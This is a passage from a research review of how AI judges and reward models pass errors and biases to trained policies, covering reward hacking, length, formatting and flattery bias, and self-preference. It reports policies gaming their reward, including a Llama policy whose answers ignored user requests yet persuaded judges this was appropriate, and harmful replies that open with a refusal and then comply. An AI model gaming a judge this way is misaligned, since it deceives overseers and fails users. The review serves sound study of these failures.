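Wang measured the depth of exploitation by how many wrong answers the judge accepted late in training, on a scale where 0 means no more than at the start and 1 means all of them. Wang measured the judge's quality before training by the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Better judges were exploited less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between quality and depth across the 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also exploited less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo) against the same policy.

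A rival explanation emphasizes how far the judge is ahead of or behind the policy. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Wang tested this idea with judge-policy pairings chosen in advance. A 3B judge is further ahead of a 0.5B policy than a 7B judge is of a 1.5B policy, both in size and in measured skill. If the gap determined how quickly a judge is fooled, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. But the 3B judge reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge, and ended up twice as deeply fooled. A second comparison between two pairings supported the same conclusion.

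These comparisons are evidence against the gap being the main influence when the judge is the stronger model, but Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5% against 61%), so the study offers little evidence about the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues. When they weakened their own judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner. Both explanations predict this result, because the change made the judge worse and also widened the gap. A decisive experiment would pair each of several judges with some policies weaker than the judge and others much stronger.

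Quality has a practical advantage for developers choosing a judge, because they can estimate it from a small set of marked answers. In a blind test on three further judges, Wang's quality measure ranked them correctly by depth, although a random guess would do so one time in six. The policies and judges were also small, and the judges could not reason before replying.

### When one judge's labels train another

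Wang limits the finding about quality to judges not fine-tuned for the job, citing other work in which more accurate mathematics checkers could still be exploited, especially after fine-tuning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuned judges on general requests such as essays and advice. Their experiment is the closest test of the full chain from a judge's labels to a model fitted to those labels to a trained policy.

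The original judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores. These small judges then served as reward models for policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge assigned a probability to every possible score, and the reward was the probability-weighted average of the scores. After training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

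Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Policies trained on these judges eventually got almost the highest possible score from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then dropped sharply. This happened with every size of judge, though larger ones delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak. Neither a KL penalty nor marking guidelines that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt prevented the drop.

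Other small judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and they reasoned before scoring. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B versions of these judges kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b too, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps, so the training looked successful by those scores alone.

The researchers then read 100 answers from a Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge. The answers didn't do what the user asked, but they included text that persuaded the judge this was appropriate. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to prevent this, but it still gave such answers high scores. The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the small Llama model above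 Gemini 2.5.

The policy had trained only against a copy of gpt-oss-120b, so a fault in the labelling model could reach the policy through a second model that had learned to judge in the same way. The copied reasoning seems to matter. When the researchers trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the policies fooled only those judges, and gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell. Yet before any policy trained on them, the two kinds of 4B judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A 14B non-reasoning judge reached 87.8 and still failed. As in the Tencent study, agreement with the original labels did little to predict what a policy would do with the remaining errors.

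The chain can thus go wrong in two ways. The small judge can make mistakes in copying the original judge, and scoring the policy's answers with the original can then reveal that the policy is exploiting those mistakes. The small judge can also share a weakness with the original, which scoring with the original again won't reveal. Only reading the answers exposed this second problem.

How the small judge acquired the weakness is less certain. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness but played no part in the labelling, so the weakness may be common among language models rather than passed on through the labels. The judges trained on scores alone are evidence against this explanation, but they aren't conclusive, because the policies trained on them may have found an easier trick first.

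### Whether missed harms grow

A safety judge's confident errors can all be in one direction. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Developers can send Jev's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, but a harmful response that Jev passes with at least 93% confidence is not rechecked. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that humans labeled harmful and confidently flagged none that they labeled harmless, so all of its confident errors were the kind a policy could exploit.

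The researchers trained Llama and Qwen policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In some runs, the reward was one minus the probability of harm Jev assigned to a response. In others, they rounded Jev's verdict to a yes or no, so a response earned either 1 or 0. They used a separate model, Qwen3Guard, to classify which responses were harmful. The table shows one Llama run of each type. Its first two columns are percentages of all responses to harmful prompts.

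| Reward and stage of training | Harmful | Harmful and confidently passed | Passed share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first 50 steps | 10.3% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Probability, steps 150–299 | 3.0% | 0.5% | 18% |
| Yes or no, first 50 steps | 17.1% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Yes or no, steps 150–299 | 16.5% | 3.9% | 24% |

With the probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Missed harm still made up a larger share of the remaining harm in nine runs, because training removed detected harm faster than missed harm.

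With the yes-or-no reward, missed harm grew in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A standard test of harmful requests would not have revealed this, because the policies' failure rate on it still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%. The yes-or-no reward rounds away small differences in the judge's scores. A harmful response that Jev rates 94% safe would otherwise earn slightly less than a harmless one it rates 99% safe, but after rounding both earn the full reward. Lee and colleagues also found that in 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts, every answer received the same yes-or-no reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. Under the probability reward, this happened in 70–75% of groups.

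The answer also depends on who decides what is harmful. When two people checked 60 responses from late in training that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, the final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3%. The annotators often disagreed, and at least one chose "harmful" for a third of the 60. Under the yes-or-no reward, missed harm grew significantly only on health prompts, and a second model used to identify harm found no significant change there. The human check covered only the end of two probability-reward runs, so it can't confirm that missed harm grew under the yes-or-no reward.

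When a different judge, the open classifier WildGuard, supplied the probabilities, missed harm as measured by the second model rose in both runs. The increase was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses. Most of the responses behind that increase began as refusals and then supplied what the user had asked for.

### Why persuasive errors spread when false facts do not

Yue and Vance found that rewards for single wrong answers hardly carried over to new questions. But Wang's and Zhou's policies both got many more wrong answers accepted on new problems, and the Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment used the same trick on prompts it hadn't been trained on.

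These results are compatible if the policies learned different things. A false fact that the judge accepts helps a policy only on the question it belongs to, such as where one novelist was born, whereas a persuasive way of answering works on many questions. A policy can lay out a confident calculation whatever the numbers are, and it can give reasons why any failure was appropriate. This is an interpretation of separate studies, none of which tested it directly.

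Several details support it. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the habit of giving them spread to new questions in all eight runs. Most of the responses behind the rise under WildGuard also shared a form, opening with a refusal. Unit tests, by contrast, run a program and ignore how it is presented. Whether a faulty program passes depends on which cases the tests for that task leave out, and faulty programs that passed did not become more common with training.

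Other differences between the experiments could explain the results. Yue and Vance used a KL penalty and gave half a point for "I don't know". Wang did neither, so Wang's policies were freer to change and had more incentive to guess. No one has identified the form that persuaded Wang's judges, as most of the accepted errors were ordinary faulty solutions. Some of what the policies learned was specific to one judge. Errors learned against the 1.5B Qwen judge barely fooled a Llama judge, although those learned against the larger Qwen judges partly did.

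A direct test would train the same policy twice against the same judge, with the same penalty and questions. The policy would answer in a few words in one run and show its working in the other. If the interpretation is right, false accepts on new questions should rise much more in the run where the policy shows its working.

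## How a preference for length and style is passed on

Writing long answers is the easiest to measure of the habits a policy can learn from its judge. A judge favours the longer of two equally good answers, so longer answers win more often in the labels. The reward model then learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy gets more reward by writing more. Researchers have mostly measured these steps in separate projects, and at several steps factors other than the judge also contribute to long answers.

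### What judges prefer

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, then asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of them. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. People tended to prefer longer answers there too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. A bias score based on this difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, where zero means the model agreed with people equally often whether they had chosen the longer or the shorter answer.

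In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5 Turbo and a smaller set from people. In both sets, the preferred and rejected answers were about equally long on average. One likely reason is that the answers all came from one model and were limited to 128 tokens. A judge's preference for length can affect the labels only if the answers differ in length. The average could also hide a bias toward length if the shorter answers were better. The team trained its reward models only on the AI labels and used them to pick the best of several answers, but did not train a policy.

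Later judges differ in their preferences for length and formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown for headings, bold type and lists. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus how often it chose the other one.

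| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

None of these models is current. Formatting mattered more than length for all of them except Llama. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs.

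The log-odds formula from earlier turns these preferences into rewards. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, Llama's +0.44 means that the longer answer wins 72% of the time. A reward model that copied this judge would give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown would become a bonus of 2.0 points.

### From the labels to the reward model

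In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how far reward models and judges favour five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they built 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

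Three people voted on each pair. Crowdworkers voted on the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers voted on the pairs for vagueness because many of the questions in those pairs needed specialist knowledge. The team then tested three judges and four reward models. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference data. The paper treats Skywork's labels as human, but the collection merges several datasets, so the origin of any one label is uncertain.

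On average, the reward models favoured the version with the added feature in over 60% of pairs, and their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%, but the results varied widely by feature. The reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists just as much. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. If the reward models and people had chosen independently at those jargon rates, they would have conflicted in about 49% of pairs. They actually conflicted in more than half, so the reward models' choices on jargon were practically no guide to what people liked.

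On sycophancy, the reward models were close to people, who chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, but the judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A developer who replaced human labellers with these judges would probably introduce a preference for flattery that the human labels didn't have.

On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was structured as a list, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4%. They suggest that reward models amplify such small imbalances.

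Some of this amplification may come from how it was measured. A reward model that matched the 54.4% exactly would give jargon a bonus of only 0.18 points, but if two answers differ in nothing else, that is enough to decide the comparison every time. Counting which version scores higher can therefore make a small bonus look like a strong preference. The study didn't train a policy, but in theory the bonus's effect on one would depend on its size and on β. At the optimum, a bonus of 0.18 points would multiply the odds of jargon by 1.2 when β is 1 and by 5.8 when β is 0.1.

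### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

To weaken the biases, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer, and no person or judge compared the new pairs. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the second column.

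| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose it | Change in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. However, the intervals exclude zero only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models chose long answers less often after retraining, but it isn't clear that they agreed with people more about which long answers should be preferred. For structure and sycophancy, agreement may have fallen. The reward models had not overvalued those features before retraining, and every added pair marked the answer with the feature as the worse one.

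### How much of the length comes from DPO

DPO can lengthen answers for a reason unrelated to the judge. Its implicit reward depends on how much training has changed the probability of a whole answer. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

implicit reward = β · Σₜ log( π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ),

where yₜ is the token at position t. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, point out that a longer answer adds more terms to this sum. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05. A 400-token answer then has an implicit reward of 2.0 and a 100-token answer one of 0.5, although no token in either has gained more than another.

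Lu and colleagues argue that preference pairs whose preferred answer is longer have too much influence on training. The DPO loss partly offsets this, because it gives less weight to a pair whose margin is already large. But a long answer contributes more tokens to each update, so the net effect has to be measured.

Their correction, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from both answers before summing the per-token values. A variant instead takes the average per token and rescales it to the usual size. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback's AI labels and measured the length of its answers to a separate set of prompts.

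| Training method | Average answer length |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 262 tokens |
| DPO | 372 tokens |
| SamPO | 339 tokens |
| Average per token | 283 tokens |

The three policies were trained on the same labels, so the differences between them come from the loss. Sampling tokens removed 30% of the growth in length seen with DPO, and averaging removed 81%. These figures are too far apart to show how much of the growth is due to DPO itself. The remaining growth includes the effect of any preference for length in the AI labels.

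The choice of training loss matters even more when the preferred answers are the shorter ones. Lu and colleagues trained the same model on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs where this was always the case. Its average on five benchmarks fell from 49.7 to 40.6 with DPO but stayed at 49.7 with SamPO.

Policies can also learn to write long answers from human labels. On HH-RLHF, which has human labels, a small policy trained with DPO wrote 250 tokens on average, against 113 with SamPO's length correction. On TL;DR, a human-labelled set of summaries, the same correction raised the average from 54 tokens to 70. AI labels don't always lengthen answers, either. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through extensive preference training, averaged 421 tokens before DPO on UltraFeedback and 422 after it.

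### When a checklist rewards length

Even an AI judge with no preference for length can reward long answers if it grades against a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

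The gains were concentrated in criteria that an answer meets by containing something, which a longer answer has more chances to do. The researchers found that these criteria were associated with longer answers that made more claims. Meanwhile, factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Strong judges preferred the trained policy when they used the checklist, but preferred the policy from before training when they rated overall quality without it. This happened even with the more accurate of the two training judges the team compared. The evidence that length caused the lower ratings is only correlational, and all the ratings came from AI judges.

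A policy can learn formatting from its reward in the same way. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares policies trained with different rubric-based AI rewards. The policy trained with the Rubric-ARM reward ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, compared with 10 for the base policy. In 56 of the 133, it claimed to have followed the instructions. It also opened 117 answers with a bold line or a heading.

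These additions broke some of the instructions. The policy failed 63% of those about capital letters. Its accuracy rose by 12 points under a more lenient check, which also tests each answer without its first line, last line or bold type. No other policy in the comparison had the habit to this extent, so training on rubrics doesn't automatically produce it. Like the long answers in Yue and Vance's experiments, such additions are easy to repeat on any new question.

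### Reward models that now penalise length

Developers have tried to remove length bias by curating preference data, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one on grade-school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words, and a version of the right answer padded to about 477 words. They judged correctness by the answer key, so the test needed no preference labels. An unbiased reward model should choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer is padded.

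The older model did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length but often chose the right answer when that answer was padded, which suggests that the model was rewarding the padding. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. A policy trained against them could learn to leave out useful working.

Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of bias inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the direction from one average to the other as a vector p of length one. They then replaced h with

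h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p, so that this part no longer affects the score. The method is called nulling, and it needs no retraining.

Nulling narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The team also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to new prompts. In a length-adjusted comparison, the corrected model's choices did better for four of the five models. This test is closer to real use than one on fixed pairs, but nobody trained a policy on the corrected scores.

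The same method reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty, and for some models a bias towards options in certain positions. It didn't work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could get right, the five models still favoured that answer 24–63% of the time. Nulling could not lower this rate without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. The researchers conclude that the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with signals the reward model needs.

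### Why suppressing length can reward something else

Features of an answer tend to occur together. A hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" makes an answer both longer and less confident. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.5 points for the hedge and adds 0.3 for the extra words, so that hedging lowers the score by 0.2 points overall. If a developer removes the length bonus, the deduction for the hedge stays the same but is no longer offset, so hedging lowers the score by the full 0.5. At the optimum with β at 0.1, training then divides the odds of hedging by about 150, compared with about 7 before the change.

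Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use this name for a correction that moves the policy onto another unwanted feature. In a simplified case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features that vary normally across the starting policy's answers, removing a length bonus of size g changes the average of another feature by

−(g / β) × covariance of that feature with length.

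Confident answers tend to be shorter, so confidence has a negative covariance with length, and removing the length bonus raises confidence. The formula also applies to true quality, so if longer answers really are better, removing the bonus lowers quality.

The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO. The reward was the score from a Skywork reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens. The team used only the prompts from UltraFeedback, not its AI labels. They trained four policies for each value of λ, and the table gives the averages. TriviaQA consists of open trivia questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

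| | Answer length | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 tokens | 56% | 81% | 60% |
| λ = 0 | 204 tokens | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| λ = 4 | 188 tokens | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| λ = 8 | 170 tokens | 41% | 84% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but with λ at 8, the policies also got many more trivia questions wrong while claiming slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would still have called the penalty a success. The changes at λ = 4 are too small to be sure of.

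It's less certain that the reward shifted to favouring confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained policies' answers, and they did not count refusals. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The loss of accuracy is better established, although its 95% interval at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%.

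A length correction can also fail by removing the correlation between score and length across prompts but not among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. Over five reward models, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the prompts. But a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, all four recent models favoured shorter answers to general requests and longer answers to mathematics problems. When one of them chose the best of 64 mathematics answers, the correction lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Nulling did better in the same re-test, but the re-test and the nulling paper share several authors.

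Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a score on a fixed set of test answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution. With the same reward model, correction and test answers, the correction can improve true quality, improve it while shifting another feature, or lower it, depending on the starting policy. The proof applies when the test answers don't come from the starting policy, as is usual with public benchmarks. To distinguish these outcomes, a developer has to measure both quality and the other features in the trained policy's own answers. The researchers surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough of these measurements reported to rule out a substitution.

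## How a judge's preference for its own text is passed on

An answer's style includes its vocabulary, sentence rhythm and way of setting out an argument, as well as its length and markdown. A judge that favours its own style will reward any policy that writes the same way. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answer by more than the answer's quality warrants. Choosing its own answer often is not enough to show self-preference, because a strong model that usually writes the better answer should usually choose it.

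### Recognition or familiarity

Researchers have proposed two causes. The judge might recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. Or it might favour any text that it finds familiar, meaning text it would have been likely to write itself. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token ).

A perplexity of 4 means each token was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model.

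Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested the second explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using conversations for which people had already chosen between two models' answers. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Most of the judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six judges in the main test chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship, although low-perplexity text may also differ in other ways that judges like. They could not run this test on GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, because they had no access to its perplexities.

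The evidence that models recognize their own text is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites one study that linked self-preference to self-recognition in three models and two that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of style by giving ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients and asking each to pick 20. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Even so, judges rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher than other models' selections, after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave at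 least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, whoever had really made them. So a judge that identifies an answer as its own may well favour it. Training pipelines rarely show the judge who wrote an answer, but hiding the author is not enough to remove the bias when the judge can read the text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing who wrote each answer made the bias about 8% smaller.

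### Separating bias from merit

Wataoka and colleagues measured GPT-4's self-preference by comparing its choices with people's. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference gives a bias score of 0.52. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. A judge that always chose GPT-4's answer would have agreed with people 88% of the time and scored 1.0, the maximum bias. The score therefore rises partly because GPT-4's answers were better.

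Questions with known answers allow a cleaner test. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They used the pairs with exactly one right answer to calculate two rates:

legitimate share = times the judge chose its own right answer / times it chose its own answer

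harmful rate = times the judge chose its own wrong answer / times its own answer was the wrong one.

Stronger models chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 between a model's accuracy and how often it preferred its own answer. This preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest judges, chose its own answer in a mathematics pair with one right and one wrong answer, its choice was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models also tended to choose their own wrong answers over right ones at a higher rate, especially in mathematics and general knowledge.

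The two figures are consistent because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is the right one in 95 of 100 mixed pairs. If the judge picks its own answer in all 95 and in 86% of the other five, about 96% of its votes for itself are correct. A developer who checked only that percentage would think the judge was nearly faultless.

The judge's labels would still teach a reward model to favor wrong answers on the questions the judge gets wrong. By the log-odds formula, an 86% preference gives the wrong answer a bonus of at least 1.8 points on these questions. The judge's mistakes are concentrated where it lacks the knowledge to correct the policy, as they were for the judges of finance questions in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

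### How much remains after a control

A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right, regardless of who wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. For each question the judge got wrong, they replaced its answer with one from another model that had also got the question wrong. They then measured the judge's extra support for its own text by subtracting the probability that it voted for the substitute from the probability that it voted for its own answer.

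They repeated four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with this control. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant. The table shows five of the results. For tasks with known answers, "worse" means wrong. For the other two tasks, language models decided which answer was worse.

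| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over support for another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open requests | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The 89.6% is an average of relative reductions in which a judge with a negative excess counts as having more than 100% of its self-preference explained, so it obscures a difference between weak and strong judges. The control removed all of Llama 3.2 3B's apparent self-preference in mathematics, but 31–40% of Qwen2.5 72B's remained across mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Qwen2.5 72B's mathematics result rests on only 20 questions, but its general knowledge result, based on 50, is similar. If a substitute answer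 came from a model closely related to the judge, the control would also subtract any preference for the model family's shared style and so understate the remaining self-preference.

Even with the control, the uncertain votes are not harmless for training, because they still don't penalise the wrong answer. The control isolates the part of their effect that favours one author over another. In the first row of the table, Qwen2.5 72B gave 54.1% support to its own wrong answers and 34.1% to other models' wrong answers. A reward model that reproduced these averages would score the judge's own wrong answers 0.16 points above the right ones, and other models' wrong answers 0.66 points below them. A policy whose mistakes resemble the judge's would therefore avoid a penalty that other policies would receive.

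The two studies disagree about whether it helps to have judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen judges favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

### A taste that many models share

Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions of products, papers and films written by humans and ones written by the same five models. The models' extra preference for their own descriptions was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which includes zero. However, all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77–95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin, as disclosed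 in the paper, runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

Other work finds that judges moderately favour other models from their own family. Żatuchin cites two studies that put this preference at between 3 and 12 points. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared each judge's preference for a related model with human labels and with the preferences of six unrelated judges, and found excess preference in most pairs of judge and related model. The effect may be smaller on a more factual task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had Claude and GPT judges decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and found no significant leniency towards agents from the judge's own family, with estimates of −0.8 and +2.5 points.

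If much of the preference is common to all models, a developer who replaces a related judge with an unrelated one will remove only part of it. In Zhou's experiments with programs, a judge's ability mattered more than whether it was related to the model that wrote them. Before any training, a small Qwen judge accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. A larger Qwen judge accepted 26% of them, and a judge from Google's Gemma family accepted 60%.

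### How familiar text gains reward

Suppose a judge's score contains a bonus for familiarity, equal to a times the log-probability it gives to the answer. If pⱼ(y | x) is that probability and q(x, y) the rest of the score, the optimum of the training objective is

πᵣ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · pⱼ(y | x)^(a/β) · exp( q(x, y) / β ).

The middle factor shifts the policy towards answers the judge would have written. When the judge is the same model as the starting policy, pⱼ equals π₀ and the two factors combine into π₀ raised to the power 1 + a/β. Training then makes the policy more likely to give the answers it already favoured. If it starts by giving one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%, and a is 1, training raises the first to 69% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.1.

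This helps when the policy's most likely answer is right, but entrenches the mistake when it is wrong. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this reward, with the log-probability taken from the current policy and the starting point reset after each round. With a and β both set to 1, the exponent doubles every round, so the 60% answer would reach 96% after three rounds. This is a limiting case, because real judges usually write a verdict instead of reporting a log-probability.

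Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used log-probabilities as the reward in GRPO runs, with the policy's starting model as the judge. They list a drift towards typical outputs as one of the changes unrelated to the hidden trait they were studying. But their policies wrote only lists of numbers or invented words, so the runs provide little evidence about ordinary prose.

A judge may also accept a related model's false claim because both models make the same factual error, even if the judge has no preference for that model's style.

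### Preference leakage

A model trained on a second model's text can acquire its style. If the second model is later used as a judge, it may favour the first. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

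For each student, the researchers compared its win rate under its teacher, W, with the average W̄ of its win rates under the two teachers in the comparison. The leakage score is the average over the two students of

(W − W̄) / W̄.

A student that wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges has a score of 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the average score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a second student model. The measure compares the judges only with each other, so a preference they share cancels out, which may be why GPT-4o and Llama show no leakage.

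The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
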